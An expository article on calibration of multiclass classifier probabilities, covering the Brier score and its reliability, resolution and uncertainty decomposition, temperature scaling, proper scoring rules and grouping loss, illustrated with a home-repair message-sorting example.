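# Calibration of Predicted Class Probabilities in Multiclass Classifiers

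## What a classifier's predicted probabilities mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as emails, photographs or medical records, into a fixed list of classes. A multiclass classifier has three or more classes. For each input, many classifiers return a predicted probability for every class, and these probabilities sum to one. They are calibrated when they match how often things happen, so that outcomes with a predicted probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) wants a confidence alongside every answer because people who act on a prediction need to know whether it is well founded or close to a random guess. Badly calibrated probabilities mislead them about this.

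Take a home-repair website that sorts customers' messages into plumbing, electrical work and carpentry. A customer writes that water is dripping through a ceiling light. For this message the classifier returns

$$f = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1),$$

which means 60% for plumbing, 30% for electrical work and 10% for carpentry. This list is the probability vector. The class with the highest probability, here plumbing, is the top prediction, and the probability of the top prediction, here 0.6, is the confidence. Suppose the job turns out to be electrical. The outcome fits the same format, with a one in the place of the true class and zeros elsewhere:

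$$o = (0,\ 1,\ 0).$$

Subtracting the one-hot outcome vector (0, 1, 0) from the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). The multiclass Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality, is computed from these differences.

### A claim about groups of inputs

The top prediction for the dripping light was wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether the probabilities were wrong. A 30% chance of electrical work allows for some electrical jobs, and one message cannot show that the 30% should have been 20% or 50%. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers a confidence of 0.7. The outcome is either 1 or 0, so the forecast must be off by 0.3 or 0.7, and only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 can match a single outcome.

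Weather forecasters met this problem long before machine learning existed. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, quote an old explanation from the UK's Met Office: a dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain, but over a long run of days with that forecast it should rain on about 80% of them. The same test works for a classifier. Collect the inputs on which its confidence was 0.7, count how many top predictions were correct, and see whether the share is near 70%. It extends to whole vectors too. Among all flowers for which a classifier returns 70% for one species of iris, 10% for another and 20% for a third, the three species should turn up in roughly those proportions. (Researchers use several definitions of multiclass calibration, which differ in how they form the groups and which entries they check.)

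Testing whether predicted probabilities are calibrated requires a group of cases, because chance averages out over many of them. Suppose a classifier reports 0.7 on inputs where it is right half the time. We can learn almost nothing from one input. On 100 independent inputs, a calibrated classifier would get about 70 right and this one about 50, with a standard deviation of about 5 in either case, so the two are hard to confuse. Small groups leave much more doubt. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a probability between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who announced 45% fifteen times would see rain on eight or more of those occasions about one time in three.

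Höltgen (2026) writes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration tells you how many events will occur "without telling you which ones". The inputs in a group share a forecast but need not be alike in any other way. Suppose the website's classifier gives plumbing 0.6 on 200 messages. In 100 of them the wording makes plumbing 90% likely, and in the other 100 only 30% likely. About 120 of the 200, or 60%, turn out to be plumbing jobs, so the forecast is calibrated. A better classifier would use the wording to give the two sets of messages different probabilities.

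### Calibration and accuracy come apart

Push that example to its limit and the classifier stops looking at the messages altogether. Say half of all messages concern plumbing, 30% electrical work and 20% carpentry, and a program returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) every time. This is the base-rate forecast: it gives every input the overall class frequencies. It is perfectly calibrated. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, prove it in one line. The output never varies, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and for every class $c$

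$$P(\text{class } c \mid f) = P(\text{class } c) = f_c.$$

The program still cannot distinguish a burst pipe from a broken shelf because it lacks resolution, the extent to which outcome frequencies differ between groups of inputs with different forecasts. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses the same constant predictor to show that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) adds that calibrated probabilities can be too uniform to support a decision. The base-rate forecast also stays calibrated only as long as the class frequencies do not change.

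A classifier can be accurate and have low calibration error even when its confidence is useless for telling easy inputs from hard ones. Suppose we keep a good classifier's top predictions but replace every confidence with its overall accuracy. If it is right on 80% of inputs, its confidence becomes 0.8 on every input. Its accuracy is unchanged, and its confidence matches that accuracy. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes this procedure and points out that readers cannot detect it from accuracy and calibration error alone, although many papers report mainly those two numbers.

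The opposite failure is an accurate classifier with inflated confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known demonstration. It compares two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes: LeNet, an old design with 5 layers, and a ResNet with 110 layers. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error was 16.5 percentage points, against 4.9 for LeNet. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping inputs by confidence.

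Guo and colleagues then corrected the ResNet's confidence without changing its predicted classes. A neural network computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Their method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number $T$ before this conversion. They fitted $T$ on held-out labelled examples. With $T = 2$, the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.473, 0.334, 0.193). The order of the classes stays the same, so the top prediction does too. On the ResNet, the calibration error fell from 16.5 points to 1.3 while accuracy did not change. Accuracy is therefore not enough to determine whether a classifier is calibrated.

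Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues in which some recent image models were among the best calibrated, so the 2017 result does not mean that better networks are always worse calibrated. But in *CalArena*, a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated, so one has to measure each classifier's calibration.

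Researchers disagree about how much weight calibration error deserves. Ferrer and Ramos think it should play no part in judging a finished classifier. In their view, a somewhat miscalibrated system that separates the classes well is far more useful than the base-rate forecast, so they would rank systems by an overall score, such as the Brier score, that rewards both calibration and separation. They keep calibration metrics for development, where an engineer can take a high value as a sign that a correction is needed. Höltgen stresses that, of two predictors equally good at telling cases apart, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. These positions are compatible, because Höltgen compares only predictors that separate cases equally well, and Ferrer and Ramos are worried about losing that separation. Ferrer and Ramos's advice seems right for choosing between classifiers, but calibration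 matters directly to someone who has already chosen one and must decide what to do with a confidence of 0.9.

### Two ways to obtain a probability vector

A classifier trained on labelled examples and a general-purpose language model produce their probabilities in very different ways. *Beyond the Hype* (Kokkodis, Demsyn-Jones and Raghavan, 2025) compares one of each at Thumbtack, an online marketplace where homeowners find tradespeople. Each model had to assign a customer's text and photographs to one of 95 categories of work.

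Their embedding-based classifier begins with OpenCLIP, a pretrained model that converts both text and images into lists of numbers called embeddings. The system averages the embeddings of the photographs, then averages the result with the embedding of the text, which leaves a single vector $x$ for each customer. The last step is softmax regression. It has a vector of weights $\beta_c$ for each class $c$, and with $K$ classes it computes

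$$f_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\beta_c \cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\beta_j \cdot x)}.$$

The product $\beta_c \cdot x$ is the raw score of class $c$. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For instance, raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing these by their sum of 10 gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) again. Kokkodis and colleagues estimated the weights from 37,634 past project descriptions. They used the category of the professional whom the customer had chosen as the true class.

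Nothing in the formula makes the output calibrated. Training helps somewhat. The standard fitting procedure, maximum likelihood, looks for the weights that make the observed classes most probable, and at that optimum the weights satisfy, for every class,

$$\sum_i \big(f_c(x_i) - o_{ic}\big)\, x_i = 0,$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples and $o_{ic}$ is the entry for class $c$ in the outcome vector of example $i$. If $x$ includes a constant entry of 1, the average predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the training data. But this treats the entire training set as one group. Confidences that are too high on some inputs and too low on others can cancel, and new inputs may differ from the old ones. Lane also cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, the two-class relative of softmax regression, is inherently overconfident even with a large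 dataset and few parameters. So one should be wary when *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) counts a "calibrated" softmax vector among the built-in advantages of classifiers over text generators. The same paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.094 on a five-class task, a gap of about nine percentage points. The built-in advantage is that the vector comes for free.

A prompted model, by contrast, receives a list of classes and an instruction, without any training on the task, and answers in text. To get probabilities, researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of words) of each possible answer, ask it to write a number for its confidence, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers. Kokkodis and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, to list the ten most likely categories with whole-number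 scores from 1 to 10, each score higher than the next. They then divided each score by the sum of the scores to get probabilities.

Dividing the scores by their total makes them sum to one, but that does not make them probabilities. The prompt asks for ten different whole numbers between 1 and 10, so a reply that follows it exactly must use each number once. The top class would therefore always get a confidence of 10/55, or about 0.18, however clear or unclear the customer's request is.

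### Acting on a confidence

The simplest use of calibrated confidence is to accept predictions above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that refers a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Thumbtack's deployed system similarly requests more information from customers when its confidence is below a threshold.

If a classifier is calibrated, the threshold for accepting its predictions can be calculated from the costs. Suppose a wrongly sorted message costs the home-repair website 10 units, and a check by an employee, assumed to make no mistakes, costs 2. At confidence $p$, accepting the prediction costs $10(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 2 when $p$ is above 0.8. If 1,000 messages pass that threshold with an average confidence of 0.9, we should expect about 100 mistakes, costing 1,000 units, whereas checking every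 message would cost 2,000. But if the classifier is overconfident and only 75% of those predictions are correct, the 250 mistakes cost 2,500 units, which is more than checking every message. The website's operators could still find a good threshold by trial and error on labelled data, but, as Silva Filho and colleagues note, they would have to repeat the search whenever the costs changed.

Some decisions need the whole vector. In the dripping light example, the vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If failing to send an electrician to an electrical fault costs 10 units and any other mismatch costs 2, sending a plumber has an expected cost of $0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 3.2$. Sending an electrician costs $0.6 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.4$, so the electrician should go, even though plumbing is the top prediction. This decision depends on the 0.3, which a check of the top prediction's confidence does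 not examine. Ferrer and Ramos show that if the vector is calibrated, choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is the best decision anyone can make from the classifier's output alone.

Several kinds of evidence help show whether real classifiers can support such decisions. Mathematical analysis shows how scores such as the Brier score penalise miscalibration, and statistical analysis shows how far a measured gap can be from the true one when the groups are small. Benchmark experiments test trained classifiers and prompted models on datasets with known answers, usually one kind of system at a time. Direct comparisons like Thumbtack's test both kinds on the same inputs. Thumbtack also tested its deployed system with live customers, but only the embedding-based one.

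## How the multiclass Brier score splits over classes

In 1950 the US Weather Bureau was trying out rain forecasts that gave a probability, and its staff needed a way to grade them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. Suppose a forecaster or a classifier gives a probability vector on each of $N$ occasions, with $C$ possible classes. Write $f_{tc}$ for the probability of class $c$ on occasion $t$, and let $o_{tc}$ be 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is

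$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(f_{tc}-o_{tc})^2.$$

The forecast for the dripping ceiling light was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the job was electrical, so the squared differences add up to 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86. The multiclass Brier score is the average of these totals over all inputs, and lower is better.

Expanding the square shows how large a total can get. If the true class of an input is $y$, its total is

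$$\sum_c f_c^2 - 2f_y + 1.$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the sum of their squares is at most 1 and the total score is at most 2. The score is 2 only when the classifier gives probability 1 to a class that does not occur, and 0 only when it gives probability 1 to the class that does.

### Three scales for one score

With two classes, Brier's formula counts every error twice. If a forecaster gives rain 0.7 and it rains, the forecasts for rain and no rain are both off by 0.3. Many authors therefore count only one of the two, which halves the score and gives a range from 0 to 1. Others divide by the number of classes $C$, so the worst possible score is $2/C$. The total for the dripping light is 0.86 on Brier's scale, 0.43 after halving and about 0.29 after averaging over the three classes.

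These conventions make published scores easy to misread, especially when there are many classes. Thumbtack's task has 95 categories. A classifier that always assigns each category a probability of 1/95 scores 0.99 on Brier's scale, which sums over classes, but only 0.01 if we average over classes. The lower figure could be mistaken for very good performance.

The `brier_score_loss` function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, halves the score by default when there are two classes and keeps Brier's range of 0 to 2 when there are more. Users can override this with the `scale_by_half` option. The developers added both the option and the multiclass score in June 2025, according to the release notes, *Version 1.7* (2025). In their three-class example, the three inputs have totals of 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24, and the function returns the average, about 0.147. With default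 settings, a score of 0.2 for a two-class spam filter and a score of 0.4 for a three-class sorter are both 0.4 on Brier's scale. The numbers below are on that scale, except where a two-class source uses the halved one.

### Why honest probabilities get the best score

Brier worried that forecasters would report probabilities they didn't believe if doing so could improve their scores. Strictly proper scoring rules remove this incentive. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, define a scoring rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating his actual probabilities.

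The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Take one input and let $q_c$ be the true probability of class $c$. The outcome $o_c$ is 0 or 1, so $o_c^2 = o_c$, and its average is $q_c$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}(f_c-o_c)^2 = f_c^2 - 2f_cq_c + q_c = (f_c-q_c)^2 + q_c(1-q_c).$$

Adding up the classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_c (f_c-o_c)^2 = \sum_c (f_c-q_c)^2 + 1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

The forecast appears only in the first sum on the right, which is zero when $f = q$ and positive otherwise.

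Suppose the true class probabilities for a message are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A classifier that returns these probabilities has an expected score of 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Returning (1, 0, 0) adds 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, for a total of 0.80. Brier criticized forecasters who give probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them.

If we summed the absolute differences instead of the squared ones, the honest vector would score 1.08 on average and (1, 0, 0) only 0.80, so false certainty would get the better (lower) score. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that the mean absolute error is not strictly proper, despite its resemblance to the Brier score.

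No forecast for this message can score better than 0.54 on average, because the remaining error comes from the outcome rather than the forecast. Hoessly therefore warns against reading a score of 0 as the mark of a perfect model. A score of 0 requires forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 that all come true, and in a field like medicine it more likely means that something is wrong with the data.

### What to compare a score with

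A Brier score means little without a reference. One candidate is the uniform forecast, which gives every class $1/C$. Whatever happens, its total is

$$\frac{1}{C} - \frac{2}{C} + 1 = 1-\frac{1}{C},$$

or about 0.667 with three classes. The base-rate forecast is usually a tougher opponent. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the inputs, this forecast scores

$$1-\sum_c \pi_c^2.$$

For the home-repair website, where the class shares $\pi_c$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, always forecasting those shares gives a Brier score of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Any other constant forecast $r$ scores worse by $\sum_c (r_c-\pi_c)^2$.

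Brier's example had ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.44. Brier pointed out that a real forecaster does not know the 30% in advance, which makes 0.42 a slightly unfair standard of comparison.

The reference score depends on the dataset, so comparing raw scores across datasets can be badly misleading. In a simulation, Hoessly fitted one model of osteoporosis and one of smoking to American health survey data, treated the predicted risks as the true ones, and drew random outcomes from them. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median score of 0.168 on the halved scale, while osteoporosis forecasts that were all too high by 0.1 had a median of 0.064. The flawed forecasts look far better only because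 about 7% of people in the data had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked. Base-rate forecasts score about 0.065 for osteoporosis and 0.194 for smoking, so the flawed osteoporosis forecasts were hardly better than base-rate forecasts.

Even the comparison with the base rate is a noisy one on small datasets. When Hoessly drew true risks evenly from 0 to 20% and simulated 300 cases at a time, perfect forecasts lost to the base-rate forecast in 6% of 5,000 runs. (The base rate here came from the same 300 outcomes, so it had the advantage that Brier complained about.)

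### One score for each class

The multiclass score is a double sum, over inputs and over classes. If we swap the order of the sums, each class gets a score of its own:

$$BS = \sum_{c=1}^{C} BS_c, \qquad BS_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_{tc}-o_{tc})^2.$$

The class Brier score $BS_c$ is the two-class score, on its halved scale, for predicting whether the class is $c$. The dripping light adds 0.36 to the plumbing total, 0.49 to the electrical total and 0.01 to the carpentry total. For the website's base-rate forecast, the class scores are $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$, or 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16, which add up to the forecast's multiclass Brier score of 0.62.

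Each class score splits further into parts that separate calibration from the other properties it measures. Brier had already noticed that his score depends on more than one property of the forecasts. In a table of 85 rain forecasts, he saw signs that the forecaster should adjust his scale, and he added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, developed this observation into the formula that meteorologists still use, with separate terms for reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

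Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found one that takes a few lines. Take a single class, say plumbing, and group the messages by the probability that the classifier gives it. Group $k$ has $n_k$ messages, all with predicted probability $P_k$, and a share $\bar o_k$ of them turn out to be plumbing jobs. The overall share is $\pi$. Now score these forecasts on the same outcomes:

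- $p$, the forecasts that the classifier issued;
- $q$, the recalibrated forecasts, which replace $P_k$ by the observed share $\bar o_k$;
- $r$, the base-rate forecast, which is $\pi$ for every message.

Writing $B$ for the class Brier score, it is trivially true that

$$B(p) = [B(p)-B(q)] - [B(r)-B(q)] + B(r),$$

because everything except $B(p)$ cancels on the right. To see what the brackets contain, suppose we forecast some number $a$ for every message in group $k$. By the same algebra as in the proof of propriety, the average squared error in that group is

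$$(a-\bar o_k)^2 + \bar o_k(1-\bar o_k).$$

The last part does not depend on $a$, so it drops out whenever we subtract one score from another. In $B(q)$ the squared part is zero as well, because there $a = \bar o_k$. This leaves

$$B(p)-B(q) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-\bar o_k)^2, \qquad B(r)-B(q) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar o_k-\pi)^2, \qquad B(r) = \pi(1-\pi).$$

These are the reliability term, the resolution and the uncertainty, and so

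$$BS_c = \text{reliability}_c - \text{resolution}_c + \text{uncertainty}_c.$$

The reliability term is the amount by which recalibrating would improve the score, so despite its name, a large value means unreliable forecasts. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate's score. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, and it does not depend on the classifier. The uncertainty terms sum over the classes to $1-\sum_c\pi_c^2$.

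For example, a classifier gives 400 of 1,000 messages a plumbing probability of 0.9, and 320 of them (80%) are plumbing jobs. It gives the other 600 a probability of 0.2, and 180 of them (30%) are plumbing jobs. The overall share of plumbing jobs is 0.5. The predictions for both groups are off by 0.1, so the reliability term is 0.1² = 0.01. The resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, and the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The class Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.20, and perfect recalibration would reduce it only to 0.19.

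The derivation assumes that the classifier uses a limited set of values. Real classifiers return numbers such as 0.6137 that may never recur, so people usually sort the forecasts into bins and use the average forecast in each bin. The terms then no longer add up to the score of the original forecasts. Suppose a bin contains equally many forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8, all perfectly calibrated. Their actual score is the average of 0.24 and 0.16, which is 0.20, but replacing them all with 0.7 gives 0.21. Siegert keeps the original forecasts and defines each term as a difference between scores. In this bin, the reliability term is 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01. It is negative because recalibrating every forecast to 0.7 would make the forecasts worse. In that case, Siegert would leave the forecasts unchanged and set the term to zero.

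Siegert also questions using the base rate as the reference. If frozen pipes make plumbing jobs more common every winter, a classifier that has learned only the season will beat a constant forecast and seem to have resolution. The same three-part identity works with a better reference. Siegert's example used a different score to evaluate forecasts of European summer temperatures. The resolution fell by nearly half when a forecast based on the previous year's temperature replaced the long-run distribution as the reference.

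### Rare classes hardly count

A class that seldom occurs and seldom gets much probability cannot contribute much to the multiclass score. For any forecast, $(f_c-o_c)^2$ is at most $f_c+o_c$, so $BS_c$ is at most the average predicted probability of the class plus its frequency. Suppose 1% of the website's messages are about gas leaks and the classifier gives this class a probability of zero every time. The class Brier score for gas leaks is then 0.01, and the same messages can add at most another 0.01 through the other classes. Missing every gas leak therefore adds at most 0.02 to the multiclass score, which can be as high as 2. The reliability term for the class is even smaller, (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0001.

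Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%. On the halved scale, a forecast of 0 has an expected score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.1125. Declaring the event impossible therefore scores better, although most of us would prefer the 25% forecast if the event were a gas leak.

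Many rare classes together can still make up most of the total. With 95 equally common classes, each contributes only about 0.0104 to the base-rate forecast's score, but the sum is 0.99. A single rare class has little effect on the total, so an analyst who cares about one should compare its class Brier score with $\pi_c(1-\pi_c)$.

### Finer groups, larger reliability terms

So far each group has contained the messages that got the same probability for one class. We can also group by the whole vector. Let $m(f)$ be the vector of class frequencies among all inputs that receive the forecast $f$; in symbols, $m(f) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid f]$. Write the error as

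$$f - o = (f-m) + (m-o)$$

and square it. The cross term is $2(f-m)\cdot(m-o)$. Among inputs with the same $f$, the factor $f-m$ is constant and $m-o$ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. With $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the sum of squared entries and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\|f-o\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|f-\mathbb{E}[o\mid f]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|o-\mathbb{E}[o\mid f]\|^2.$$

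The first term on the right is the full-vector reliability term. It is zero only if every vector the classifier returns matches the class frequencies among the cases that receive it. The other term is the score that would remain after perfect recalibration, and it equals uncertainty minus resolution.

There is a third way to group, coarser than the others. Treat every pair of an input and a class as a separate item, with a forecast $f_{tc}$ and a gap $f_{tc}-o_{tc}$. We can then form groups

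- by probability value alone, which puts every 0.3 in one group whichever class it belongs to;
- by class and value, which separates the 0.3s for plumbing from the 0.3s for carpentry;
- by class and whole vector, which also separates the 0.3 for electrical work in (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the one in (0.1, 0.3, 0.6).

In every case, the reliability term is a sum over the groups, where each group contributes the square of its average gap times its number of items, divided by $N$.

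Each grouping cuts up the groups of the one before it, and this can only increase the term. Suppose we cut a group into parts with shares $w_j$ and average gaps $a_j$. The average gap of the uncut group is $\sum_j w_ja_j$, and by Jensen's inequality for the convex function $x^2$,

$$\Big(\sum_j w_ja_j\Big)^2 \le \sum_j w_ja_j^2.$$

In plain words, forecasts that are too high can cancel against forecasts that are too low as long as they sit in the same group, and cutting the group stops the cancelling. The two sides are equal only when all the parts have the same average gap. It follows that

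$$\text{reliability}_{\text{value}} \le \text{reliability}_{\text{class, value}} \le \text{reliability}_{\text{vector}}.$$

The Brier score does not depend on how we group the inputs, so if a different grouping raises the reliability term, it lowers the rest of the score by the same amount. On a finite test set, finer groups also contain fewer inputs, so chance raises the measured reliability term further.

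The uniform forecast shows how much the coarsest grouping can hide. On the home-repair website it gives 1/3 to everything. Exactly one class in three occurs for each message, so by value alone it is perfectly calibrated. By class it is not, because the real shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reliability term is

$$(0.333-0.5)^2 + (0.333-0.3)^2 + (0.333-0.2)^2 \approx 0.047.$$

This is just the difference between the two reference scores, 0.667 and 0.62.

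Murphy had drawn a similar distinction in 1972 between what he called scalar and vector partitions of the score. The scalar partition treats each probability as a separate forecast and groups these by value, while the vector partition groups forecasts by their full set of class probabilities. His new vector partition of 1973 kept the reliability term of the earlier one and changed the rest so that uncertainty had its own term.

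### Six orderings of one vector

Grouping predictions by class can also hide miscalibration, even when every class looks perfectly calibrated. Suppose a classifier predicts the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in each of the six possible orders equally often. Three of these orders are rotations of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and are called even, while the other three are called odd. Suppose the true class frequencies differ between the even and odd orders as follows.

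| Forecast | True class frequencies | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.48 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.48 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.48 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.60 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.60 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.60 |

The multiclass Brier score is 0.54, the average of the last column. The first class has a predicted probability of 0.6 in two of the forecasts, where its true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.5, which average 0.6. It has a predicted probability of 0.3 in two others, where its true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. Where its predicted probability is 0.1, its true frequency is also 0.1. The predictions for the other classes also match their average true frequencies, so the reliability term computed by class and predicted value is exactly 0.

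However, none of the forecasts in the table matches the true frequencies. Each has one entry that is 0.1 too high and another that is 0.1 too low, so the full-vector reliability term is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Replacing the forecasts with the true frequencies would lower the score to 0.52, but checking one class at a time would not reveal the errors.

DeGroot and Fienberg noted that a forecaster whose whole probability vectors are calibrated stays calibrated when we merge the classes into two groups, but a forecaster who is calibrated for rain against no rain may not be once we divide rain into several kinds. The six orderings are the most extreme example possible with three classes, because every way of merging three classes into two groups sets one class against the rest, and this classifier is calibrated for every such grouping.

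The difference can affect decisions. Suppose a wrongly sorted message costs 10 units and having an employee check a message costs 3.5. At a confidence of 0.6, accepting the prediction has an expected cost of 4, so the website's operators would check every message. But for the even orderings, the top prediction is right 70% of the time, so accepting it would have an expected cost of 3.

### Other scores, and a loss that recalibration cannot reach

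The split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty does not depend on squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived it for every strictly proper score with any finite number of classes. Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected score of forecast $p$ when the true probabilities are $q$. Bröcker defines the entropy $e(q) = s(q,q)$, the score of a forecaster who knows the truth, and the divergence $d(p,q) = s(p,q)-s(q,q)$, the price of saying $p$ instead. Then the expected score is

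$$e(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\,d(\pi,m) + \mathbb{E}\,d(f,m),$$

which is uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the Brier score the divergence is the squared distance between the vectors. For the logarithmic score, $-\log f_y$, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, and the full-vector reliability term of the six orderings comes to about 0.025 with natural logarithms.

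Each class Brier score is itself a proper score, whereas the logarithmic score has no useful split over classes. We can write the logarithmic score as a sum in which class $c$ contributes $-\log f_c$ when it occurs and nothing when it does not. But these parts are not proper scores, because a forecaster graded on only one of them would always announce a probability of 1 for that class.

Bröcker also asks whether resolution belongs in the formula and finds fairly good support for including it. Suppose we could imitate forecaster B by adding random noise to forecaster A's forecasts. Then A is at least as well informed as B, and A's resolution is at least as high under every proper score.

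Resolution does not tell us how much better a classifier could have been with the same inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, get at this by continuing to cut the groups until each contains only inputs that look exactly alike. Let $Q$ be the true class probabilities given everything in the input. For the Brier score their identity reads

$$\mathbb{E}\|f-o\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|f-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m-Q\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[1-\|Q\|^2\big].$$

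The first term is again the reliability term, and the middle term is the grouping loss, the part of the score that comes from giving the same forecast to inputs with different probabilities. In the paper's example, an event has a probability of 90% for half the inputs and 10% for the other half, while the classifier always predicts 50% and is therefore perfectly calibrated. Its score on the halved scale is 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss and 0.09 is uncertainty that no classifier could remove with these inputs.

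Post-hoc recalibration, which maps a classifier's scores to better probabilities, can reduce only the reliability term. It cannot reduce the grouping loss because it treats inputs with identical score vectors identically. Reducing that loss requires a classifier that keeps more of the information in the input. Because $Q$ is not observed, the grouping loss has to be estimated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a stronger model as a stand-in for $Q$, which makes the estimate only as good as that model. The last term is irreducible only for the given inputs. For example, a photograph of the ceiling might resolve uncertainty that the customer's text leaves.

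### How much of the score comes from the top prediction

Much of the work on calibration covers only the confidence, so it helps to know how much of the Brier score depends on the confidence. The three possible outcomes give these totals for the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Class that occurs | Total | Part from the top class |
|---|---|---|
| The one given 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| The one given 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
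| The one given 0.1 | 1.26 | 0.36 |

When the top prediction is wrong, the top class adds 0.36 to the score whichever other class occurs, so the difference between 0.86 and 1.26 comes entirely from the other classes' terms.

In general, the top class supplies at least half of the score when the top prediction is right and at most half when it is wrong. If the prediction is right with confidence $p$, the top class adds $(1-p)^2$. The other probabilities sum to $1-p$, so their squares add at most $(1-p)^2$. If the prediction is wrong, the top class adds $p^2$. The class that occurred had a probability of at most $1-p$, so it adds at least $p^2$. Over the six orderings, the top prediction is right 60% of the time, and the top class supplies 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 of the 0.54. An evaluation that records only the confidence and whether the answer was correct can compute this 0.24 but not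 the 0.30 from the other classes.

### A lower score need not mean better calibration

An older documentation page for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* said that a lower score means better calibrated predictions. The developers have since removed this sentence. Scikit-learn's current guide, *Probability calibration*, warns that a model may have a lower score despite worse calibration because it is much better at telling cases apart.

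In the plumbing example, the classifier has a lower class Brier score than the base-rate forecast (0.20 against 0.25), even though the base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated and the classifier has a reliability term of 0.01. Two classifiers compared on the same inputs have the same uncertainty term, so a lower score means only that reliability minus resolution is lower. This can happen even when calibration gets worse, if resolution rises by more.

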